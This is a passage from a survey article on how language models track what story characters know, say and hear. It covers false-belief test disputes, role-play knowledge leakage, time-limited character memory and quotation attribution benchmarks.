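The model's answers about the facts were also inconsistent. It could usually name the person who moved the object to its final location. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, it again favoured the person who moved the object later. OLMo therefore had some success predicting David's belief about the garage while failing to identify him as the person who put the wine there. The result was the same when the questions used the same verb.

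### The dispute over altered stories

An earlier version of this check was part of a dispute that began in 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others. Successive early versions of GPT-3 solved about 40 and 70 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the level of nine-year-olds. He argued that we must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists use on people.

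Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the false belief should disappear. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the answer Ullman counted as wrong. The middle column is for sentences with "believes" or "thinks", and the last column is for "She loves eating" in Sam's story and "will look for the cat" in John's.

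| Alteration | "Believes" or "thinks" | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark tells John about the move by phone | 97% | 94% |
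| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply. The failures are evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general method for working out beliefs. They are weaker evidence of how often the model would fail, because Ullman selected the examples and did not report a failure rate.

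Some of the alterations are less fair than others. If Sam cannot read, Sam has no reason to believe the bag holds either popcorn or chocolate, so the story has no clear right answer. The last story adds that John and Mark "don't know what happened in the room when they were away", which could lead a reader to suspect that someone moved the cat again. Rivière and colleagues' sentences about Marta don't have this problem, and they revealed a similar error. In every row of the table, the wrong answer is less likely in the last column, which fits the later finding about "thinks". With the transparent bag, the sentence without "believes" even produced the right answer. Ullman had at first reported a wrong answer there too, but then found that an accidental double space in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

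Kosinski revised the tasks and added controls. In the final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and a copy of all four with the contents and the label swapped. For each of the eight stories, the model completes one sentence about the facts and one about the belief. It solves the task only if it completes all 16 correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the revised tasks and ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still gives the old figure of 93 per cent for GPT-3.5.

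The fall from 93 to 20 per cent shows how much the first result depended on the lack of controls, but it exaggerates how much the answers changed. A model that completed each sentence correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 16 correctly in only about 19 per cent of tasks (0.9^16). The comparison of ChatGPT-4 with six-year-olds is also loose, because the children in earlier studies had not taken these tasks or been scored by this rule.

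The new controls only partly answer Ullman. ChatGPT-4 passed a story in which a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, much like the friend in Ullman's version. But the cousin calls after Sam has read the label, whereas Ullman found that models err most when she reads it last. In Kosinski's control where Sam looks into the bag and then reads the label, ChatGPT-4 still answered "chocolate" 11.5 per cent of the time. The final sentence also changed from what Sam "believes" to what she tells a friend on the phone, which avoids the hint in the verb "believes".

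*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira and colleagues, 2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wide range of tasks and found that they failed on examples designed to trip them up, which suggested that shallow rules explained their successes.

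Failures of this kind can also have other causes. Pi and Vadaparty (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to the summary in Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications outright removed many of the errors. On this reading, the errors come more from missing knowledge about transparent containers than from poor reasoning about beliefs. The evidence is not conclusive, because a sentence that says what the character can see also makes the answer easier to find in the text.

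Defenders of the models can also reply that people fail altered stories. Ullman's paper has no human comparison group, and only about 35 per cent of the studies covered by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on the same task. The reply has some force, because even the attentive readers in the 2022 study were wrong about one time in six, and the word "thinks" misled them as it did the models. A few errors therefore don't show that a model lacks an ability that people have. But GPT-3.5 gave its wrong answers with near certainty, and it is hard to believe that most adults would say Sam expects chocolate in a bag she filled with popcorn herself. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test people and models on the same altered stories.

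Ullman and Kosinski also disagree about what a pass would mean. Ullman holds that a test can be valid for children and still reveal little about a machine, because we know the machine works differently. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend borrowing methods from animal research, where experimenters try to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations. Tracking narrative state is a narrower matter because it concerns only a model's outputs. A model could do it with or without a theory of mind.

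### Results for newer models

By 2024 GPT-4 had reached or passed the human level on standard false-belief stories, according to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared it with 1,907 people. In 2026 the best models make hardly any errors on such stories. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In every condition, GPT-5 gave about 100 per cent to the container where the character believed the object was and 0 to the one that held it. GPT-4o's answers varied much more. The task comes from a 2007 psychology paper, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers varied the names, colours and objects.

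*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with four options per question. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged more than 80 per cent, and scores on the older kinds of question were close to the maximum. Across all the models, scores were about 15 per cent lower for second-order false beliefs than for first-order ones. GPT-5.1 scored only 62 per cent on a task about the link between seeing and knowing, which every false-belief story depends on. The prompt told the models to reply with just an option letter, so they may do better when they can reason first.

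Unfamiliar and longer stories are harder. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories in which characters move between rooms at random, apart from a few planned events. Bob might see Alice enter one room but miss her later move to another, and the question is where Bob thinks she is. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 got every question right when the events followed the Sally and Anne story. They scored 75 and 87 per cent on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96 per cent on stories from the program.

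In a harder version, with 100 events and second-order questions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 were only 9 points apart. With 100 stories per model, that gap could be partly due to chance, but it is small for models released years apart. Every model did better on a question about the facts than on one about beliefs. But the factual question would be easier anyway, because it asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which tells the model which event to look for.

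Several of the most informative findings come only from small or old models. Rivière and colleagues' results on training and on the character who moved the object come from models of up to 13 billion parameters. Evidence for the effect of "thinks" comes from GPT-3 and from open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the failures Ullman reported are from GPT-3.5. Trott and colleagues think the leading closed models, which they did not test, would plausibly score higher on their passages. A high score would not show whether a model's answers about Marta change with what David knows. Testers could check this without access to the model's probabilities by estimating them from repeated completions, as Kosinski did by collecting 1,000 completions of the same sentence from ChatGPT-4. They would need new passages, because the original 192 have been public for years.

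## Whether characters act and speak only on what they know

Asking a model where Marta thinks the letter is gives it a hint that her belief matters. A model writing the next scene gets no such hint, but it must still send her to the kitchen drawer and keep her from mentioning the clock.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models can infer what a character knows and use that to predict and judge the character's actions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models were asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see inside the closed can. Random guessing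 would score 50 per cent on each question.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing on a question with two answers would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 15 per cent means that GPT-4o usually answered as if Mary knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control instead of offering to help. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, and its reasoning considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the toolbox held a snake.

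Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 96.9 per cent of actions correctly and judged 84.1 per cent correctly. GPT-4o rose to 82.8 per cent on actions but only 42.2 per cent on judgments. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to either model.

In every story, the main character is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A score of 98 per cent therefore doesn't show that a model can tell characters who know from characters who don't. The judgment question is also ambiguous, since someone might call paying for mouldy crisps unreasonable only because it turned out badly. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, so the answers to it are better evidence of the gap.

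### Next actions and impossible knowledge

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, built two harder tests from 500 stories people had published online. They shortened the stories automatically and had GPT-5 find or add a fact that one character could not know but that would change what the character did next. Human annotators revised about 40 per cent of the items and removed phrases that gave away the character's ignorance.

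In the first test, a model reads a passage of about 93 words and chooses the character's next action. For example, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog, but it doesn't come back. The model must choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he hasn't seen the injured person. A standard false-belief story mentions both an object's old and new locations, and a model can choose between them. In this passage, Mark is simply unaware of the injured person, so the text contains no false belief for a model to choose.

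The second test is a narrow form of plot-hole detection. The researchers rewrote one event in each story so that a character acts on knowledge they cannot have. A model reads the 500 original and 500 altered stories, which average 601 words, and decides whether each is consistent. If it reports an error, it must also mark the faulty sentences. The score for marking is the number of words the model's selection shares with the faulty passage, divided by the number of words in either. If the faulty passage has 20 words and the model marks those and 10 others, it gets 20/30, or about 0.67.

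One altered story is about a girl called Beatrice, who privately thinks of her visits to an old woman in the forest as "secret witch training". The Duke uses exactly these words when he finds her. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reported no error in the story. A charitable reader might suppose that Beatrice had talked about her visits at home, so some items are still debatable even after human checking.

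| | Next action | Original stories accepted | Altered stories caught | All stories | Overlap with faulty passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 35% | 82% | 59% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 85% | 30% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 57% | 74% | 49% | 62% | 0.26 |
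| DeepSeek-R1 (V3.2) | 57% | 94% | 27% | 61% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% | 0.03 |
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% | 0.61 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on next actions and on all stories together. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, and Gemini 3 Pro found fault with most of the correct ones, so neither distinguished correct stories from faulty ones well. Yang and colleagues also report a combined score for marking errors, in which a correct story counts as 1 if the model accepts it. This score is misleading because a model that accepted every story would get 0.50. GPT-4o gets 0.48 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.38, although Gemini was far better at finding the faulty passages.

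Larger models were only slightly better at choosing the next action. Llama 3.1 scored 51 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 55 per cent with 70 billion. Longer reasoning also made little difference, with GPT-5 scoring 57, 58 and 58 per cent at low, medium and high effort. Scores were similar when models described the next action in their own words and GPT-5 compared their answers with the options, so showing models the options doesn't seem to be the problem.

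The human scores come from two undergraduates, a narrow sample of readers, who answered 50 questions per task. If that means 50 answers in total, sampling error alone gives a range of about 81 to 97 per cent for predicting next actions, which is still well above every model. For judging whole stories the range is about 63 to 86 per cent, which includes Claude Opus 4.5's 68 per cent. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that people are better than the models at predicting next actions, but only weak evidence that they are better than the best model at noticing impossible knowledge.

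### Unable to track, or not applying it

Models might get these stories wrong because they can't work out who knows what, or because they can but don't do so unprompted. Yang and colleagues tested this by telling models to pay attention to what the characters know. Accuracy on next actions rose by 14.8 points on average, and the best score was 85 per cent. Accuracy in judging whole stories rose by 12.6 points. These gains suggest the second explanation, because the instruction contains no information about the story and should have helped little if models couldn't work out the characters' knowledge. The effect of the reminder in SimpleToM also supports this explanation.

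But the right next action is always the one in which the character doesn't know the fact. A model could improve by taking the instruction as a hint to choose that option every time. Ruling this out would require a second version of each story, in which Mark sees the injured person and should call for help. The improvement in judging whole stories is harder to explain this way, because half of those stories contain no error.

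Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, had models write down what a character knows and doesn't know before answering questions. On BigToM, a set of questions about everyday stories, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs from 41.1 to 86.0 per cent. Its accuracy on all questions, including questions about characters whose beliefs are true, also rose, from 66.6 to 88.7 per cent, so it had not simply started to treat every character as ignorant. The newest model they tested, GPT-4o, improved from 88.6 to 96.5 per cent on false beliefs.

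Some errors remain even when models get a lot of help. In a simpler version of the error-marking task, Yang and colleagues highlighted both the character's faulty action and the passage that introduces the hidden fact, and told models to focus on what characters know. Overlap with the faulty passage in the altered stories rose from 0.12 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.47 to 0.80 for Gemini 3 Pro. People scored 0.86 with the highlighting alone. Highlighting only the faulty action raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.47 to 0.68, so finding the relevant passage is evidently part of the difficulty. This result also suggests that highlighting helps without the instruction, although the researchers conclude that it brought no clear improvement.

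Story conventions could also mislead a model. Narrators seldom mention a bleeding stranger unless someone is about to find him, so a model may choose the call to 911 because it predicts that the call will come later in the story. That would still be a wrong answer to what Mark does next, but the error would be in timing. A tester could check for this by asking separately what Mark will do in the next minute and what he will have done by the end of the scene.

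In strong models, the gap probably comes more from failing to apply knowledge unprompted than from being unable to track what characters know, but the best prompted score was 85 per cent, so both may contribute. Drożdż and Heilbron found the reverse pattern for objects, where base models did well on implicit tests and badly on direct questions. Because tracking was defined earlier by what models write, a story in which Mark calls an ambulance for someone he hasn't seen still counts as a tracking failure, even if the model would have answered correctly when asked.

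### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

In games and simulations, software often records what each character can see or hear and passes that record to a model that speaks as one of them. The model then doesn't have to infer what its character perceived, but it must still avoid revealing what the character didn't perceive. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of this with 480 short scenes. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less.

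Each scene is half of a matched pair. Its twin differs only in the hidden fact, which names an object and a place. A reply uses the target if it mentions the object or place from its own scene, and the foil if it mentions one from the twin. The score for a reply, which Zhang calls net use, is

D = I(target) − I(foil),

where I is 1 if the reply mentions the fact and 0 if not. Zhang averages D over the scenes and multiplies by 100.

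In one pair of scenes, a volunteer called Mira Sen is present when Alex says the glove is in the church, but the record marks the remark as inaudible to her. In the twin scene, Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. In each scene, a companion then asks Mira what she learned about the item and its location. Speaking as Mira, Qwen3.5-9B replied in the first scene that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, though he wasn't speaking to her directly. It said the same of the broom in the stairwell in the second. The first row of the table scores these replies, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

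| Reply | Glove in the church | Broom in the stairwell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira repeats what Alex said | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1, or 100 points |
| Mira guesses "the church" both times | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Mira says she heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Lucky guesses therefore cancel out, and a high score means that the hidden fact affected what the character said. When Zhang asked Qwen3.5-9B in a separate prompt whether Mira had heard the remark, the model correctly answered no.

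Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters showed an average leak of 67 points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know, and 72 points when it was in English but inaudible. When asked what the character perceived, ten of the models answered correctly in at least 87 per cent of the foreign-language scenes, and nine did so for inaudible speech. In the foreign-language scenes where a model had answered correctly, the leak was still 68 points. Mistakes about what the character perceived therefore explain little of the leak, which supports the view that models fail to apply what they can report.

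Asking what information Mira got suggests that she got some. This wording increases leakage, but plenty remains without it. In Zhang's main set of scenes, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next. In a second set of scenes, hidden actions also leaked, at 61 points, as did private messages, at 72. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

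In the version most relevant to fiction, the model writes the character's line as the scene's author. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for inaudible speech, only 6 points below role-play in each case. Zhang suggests that models learned this from stories, which often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak in role-play by about 20 points, but also made characters 9 points less likely to mention things they were allowed to know.

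Most proprietary models did far better. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These models used the same information in about 99 per cent of replies when the character had access to it, so their low leaks weren't due to withholding it in every case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, leaking 26 points when the record listed the character's languages and 36 when it included an explicit statement that the character had not understood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for inaudible speech.

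More reasoning helped some models and not others. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak fell from 26 points at low reasoning effort to 3 at high effort. On average across seven open-weight models, turning reasoning on made no difference to the leak for foreign speech and lowered it by 8.5 points for inaudible speech. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose leak fell from 73 points to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's leak for foreign speech rose from 63 points to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was.

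A good score in one format may not carry over to another. Gemma-4-31B's leak rose from 0 in one version of the inaudible scenes to more than 60 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. Qwen3.8-27B's leak rose from 9 points to 68 with a different description of the character. Both effects recurred in new scenes. When Zhang changed the layout, the description, the system prompt and the question together, the leak rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Testing those four in more than one format makes their low scores more convincing.

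Zhang also tried several ways of filtering the input. In one, the model first lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from the list. This cut the leak by about 65 per cent on average, but only worked when the list was accurate. For foreign speech, GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91 per cent of its lists. In the most reliable method, software does the filtering instead of the model, replacing each event the character can't perceive with whatever remains observable, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Across the four kinds of hidden event, this reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero without making characters less willing to say what they did know. Deleting the events also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32 per cent of replies, compared with 100 per cent when the events were replaced.

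These scenes are short, come from templates and contain one hidden fact each, and the record lists who perceived it. GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect result does not show that it would pass Yang and colleagues' tests, in which a model has to work out for itself that Mark can't see into the brush. There is also little evidence about knowledge errors in long stories that models write themselves. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 films and kept a list of established facts, which could include what the player's character had not yet learned. The best model, GPT-5.2, went 20 turns without a contradiction in 42 per cent of the stories, but the paper's categories don't separate knowledge errors from other contradictions.

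### What a character may know at a given point in a novel

A model playing a character from a published book may know the ending from its training. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep to what the character knows, using 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each question specifies a moment in the story, so a first-year Harry should not be able to say who his wife is. Other questions depend on who was present. At Christmas in their first year, Ron can say that he saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak, but Hermione, who was not there, should say that she didn't. Because the right answer differs between characters, a model can't pass by always claiming or always denying knowledge.

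GPT-4o and other leading models of the time made frequent errors. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and told it what the character should know at that moment, which made its verdicts much more accurate than when it relied on its memory of the books.

Later systems try to stop characters from revealing future events by attaching a time to each fact. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Living the Novel*, built characters from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* and asked them 100 questions about events still to come. Two versions whose memory left out later events said they did not know in 87 and 91 per cent of cases on average. Systems without this memory, including GPT-4o, did so in only 27 to 42 per cent. Every question in this test is about the future, however, so a character who claimed to know nothing at all would get full marks. *DREAM* (2026) also adds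 times to characters' memories. In comparisons on leaks of future knowledge, it beat two retrieval systems without these times more than 80 per cent of the time, and more than 90 per cent with some types of model.

Failures to hold back knowledge from training resemble the leaks in Zhang's scenes. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) first asked models whether a character would know, for example, a modern concept or someone from another fictional world. It then asked the character a factual question about the same thing, with an option to decline. GPT-5.5 recognised 87 per cent of the limits but declined only 45 per cent of the factual questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 94 per cent and declined 64 per cent. The right response is again always ignorance, and models may treat the exercise as a quiz because the multiple-choice options include a correct fact. Still, the same models had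 usually already recognised the limit in a separate prompt.

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents KBF-QA, a test with 4,386 questions about eight novels, including *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and *A Study in Scarlet*. Characters must answer the 2,442 questions whose answers they could know at the relevant point in the story and decline the 1,944 whose answers they could not. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option to say that the character can't answer from their own knowledge.

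Two of the questions are for Dr Seward in *Dracula*. He can say where his patient went after slipping away one night, because he and his attendants found the man in the grounds of a deserted house. But he shouldn't be able to answer whom his friend Lucy was imitating in private, because she recorded this only in her diary and nothing suggests he has learned of it.

If a is accuracy on the n questions the character can answer, and r is accuracy on the m questions the character should decline, the combined score is

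(n + m) / (n/a + m/r).

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either accuracy is low. A character who always declined would have a = 0, and the researchers set the score to zero in that case. All the systems below use GPT-5 mini.

| System | Answers what the character can know | Declines what the character can't know | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
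| Retrieves passages from the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, an earlier character system | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem, the researchers' system | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem with those limits assigned at random | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Retrieving passages from the whole book helped characters answer more questions correctly, but they declined only a tenth of the questions they should have declined. A relevant passage can describe something the character never saw. ReverieMem gives each character a memory of the scenes they were in and retrieves other facts only if the character could have learned them. Without that restriction, characters answered fewer questions correctly and declined fewer of those they should have declined, even though the system had the same facts available.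 With random restrictions, characters still declined most of the questions they should have, but also many that they should have answered.

The comparison is partly circular, because the same kind of label controls what ReverieMem can retrieve and decides which questions a character should decline. When a character should decline, the system therefore cannot retrieve the fact. ReverieMem's 81 per cent shows that the restriction works when the labels are right, and the researchers had checked them by hand. The score is little evidence of whether GPT-5 mini could have worked out the labels itself. Given only a profile of the character, the model declined 38 per cent of the questions it should have, but it had no text of the novel from which to infer who knew what. A better test of tracking would give a model the novel up to a chosen scene, without labels, and ask it to answer the same two questions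 in the role of Dr Seward.

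## Who has said what, and who heard it

Suppose Marta finds her letter behind the clock and demands to know why nobody told her. To write that scene, a model has to track that Ines promised Tomas she would keep quiet and that Marta wasn't there to hear it. Most tests cover only one of the abilities this requires: naming the speaker of a line, recalling what a character said earlier, or identifying who was present.

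### Naming the speaker of a line

Researchers call the task of identifying who said what "quotation attribution". Their main resource is the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus (Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst, 2022). It began with 35,978 quotations from 22 novels, and six more novels followed in 2023. Two literature students independently labelled each of the original novels and then settled their disagreements.

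The corpus divides quotations into three types. An explicit quotation comes with the speaker's name, as in "replied Elizabeth". An anaphoric one comes with a pronoun or a description, such as "said his lady", which the reader must match to a character. An implicit one has no label, so the reader must infer the speaker from the conversation. Implicit quotations are the most common, at about 37 per cent, but the mix varies greatly between books. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* 84 per cent of quotations are explicit, compared with 12 per cent in Dostoevsky's *The Gambler*.

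Accuracy is the share of quotations for which a system names the right character. The system usually gets a list of the characters and their other names, so "Lizzy" and "Elizabeth" count as the same answer. Researchers also tend to score only characters with at least ten quotations, which leaves out about half the speakers in the original 22 novels. Both choices make the task easier than following the dialogue in an unfamiliar book.

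Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, gave the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 up to 4,096 tokens of a chapter at a time. They numbered every quotation and had the model name the speakers in order. It averaged 90.6 per cent on the 22 novels, compared with 78.5 per cent for BookNLP+, a program trained for the task.

Since most of the novels are classics, the researchers checked whether the model was relying on memory. They replaced the speaker's name throughout a passage, told the model the title and author, and asked who was speaking. In a passage from *Persuasion*, for example, Anne Elliot became Emma. Answering "Anne" instead of "Emma" meant the model was using its memory of the book rather than the passage. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the model gave the original name 23 per cent of the time and the new name 59 per cent. Across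 the novels, its accuracy in quotation attribution had almost no correlation with how often it gave the original name (0.09), but a correlation of 0.52 with how often it gave the new one.

This is fairly good evidence that memorised books don't explain most of the score. A model could still use its memory of a book when that memory agrees with the text, and the name swap can't detect this. Memorised labels are also an unlikely explanation, because Llama 3 scored 88.5 per cent on the six later novels, whose labels appeared after its training data ended. On a new novel it scored 97.9 per cent, but BookNLP+ scored 98.5, so the dialogue in that book must be easy to attribute. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters made only three errors in 1,442 quotations from the same novel.

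In August 2026, a much smaller system outperformed the eight-billion-parameter model. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) trained ModernBERT, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it, to identify the speakers of all the quotations in a 2,000-token passage at once. They tested it on novels that were not used in this training.

| System | All | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
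|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 78.5% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| ModernBERT, quotations attributed together | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |

Implicit quotations were the hardest for all three systems. Increasing the context from 500 to 2,000 tokens raised ModernBERT's accuracy on them slightly, from 86.9 to 89.3 per cent.

These figures depend on the list of characters. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues, 2023) divides the full job into four steps: identifying the characters, linking names and pronouns to them, finding the quotations, and naming the speakers. Mistakes in the early steps carry over to the last. Michel and colleagues ran the full process without a character list on passages from another collection. Their system scored 77.5 out of 100 for how well it grouped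 each speaker's lines, while the standard version of BookNLP scored 68.1.

### How a continuation test for speakers could work

A high score in quotation attribution doesn't require much tracking, because the surrounding lines often give away the speaker. Suppose Marta's story continues the next morning:

> Marta looked across the breakfast table at Tomas and Ines. "The bank's letter isn't in the drawer," she said.
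>
> "Perhaps you took it on the ferry," said Tomas.
>
> "I left it here before I went," said Marta.
>
> "It's behind the hall clock. I promised not to tell you," said

A continuation test would compare the probabilities of "Ines" and "Tomas" as the next word. The right answer is "Ines", because she made the promise. If the tester had stopped one line earlier, just before "Marta", a model could have found the answer without understanding the dialogue, since speakers in a two-person exchange usually alternate. An older attribution program that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested on their corpus uses this rule to assign some unlabelled quotations to whoever spoke two quotations back. In the last line, the rule would wrongly choose Tomas.

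Speech style is another shortcut. If Ines were the only character who apologised all the time, and the last line began with "I'm so sorry", a model could pick her without tracking any promise.

A matched pair would control for both shortcuts. In the second version of the story, Ines hides the letter, and Tomas watches from the stairs and promises to keep quiet. The breakfast scene is identical, but the right answer is now "Tomas". Comparing the log-odds of "Ines" over "Tomas" between the two versions should largely cancel any preference due to alternation or the style of the last line. A model could still pass by choosing the name closest to the word "promised", so both versions should include an unrelated promise by the other character.

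Few published tests of speech work like this. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 78 benchmarks for their taxonomy and found that perspective, the category that includes speaker attribution, was nearly absent. Some items in the *Persuasion* test are similar because they hide the name after a verb such as "repeated". But that test has the model write a name instead of comparing its probabilities, and the items were meant to detect memorised books.

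Scripts suit such tests because every line has a speaker's name that a tester can hide. *Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes TVShowGuess, a 2022 dataset of multiple-choice questions about who is speaking. A model can legitimately succeed by recognising how a character speaks, so a good score would be evidence that it knows the characters, but not necessarily that it tracks what has happened to them. The task also has practical uses. *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas* (2026) describes a system that starts from provisional speaker labels and lets a model look up more information before it names the speaker of a line.

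### Recalling what a character said

*If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents LifeState-Bench, which tests memory over a series of scenes. The benchmark uses *Hamlet*, with the characters renamed, and a new script written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After each episode, a model playing one of the characters answers questions about who it is, what has happened, and its relationships with the other characters. One question for Hamlet is "Who did the ghost say killed your father?" A second model compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it out of 100.

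The scores below are for models that received the full text of the earlier episodes:

| Model | Script | Identity | Facts | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Hamlet* | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | *Hamlet* | 84.3 | 62.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Hamlet* | 86.4 | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | New script | 83.6 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | New script | 85.4 | 75.5 | 62.9 |
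| DeepSeek-R1 | New script | 87.6 | 74.7 | 67.4 |

Llama scored higher with the text in its context than after being trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on the earlier episodes instead, its score for facts in *Hamlet* fell to 53.6 with one method and 43.7 with another. Llama's scores also tended to fall as the story went on.

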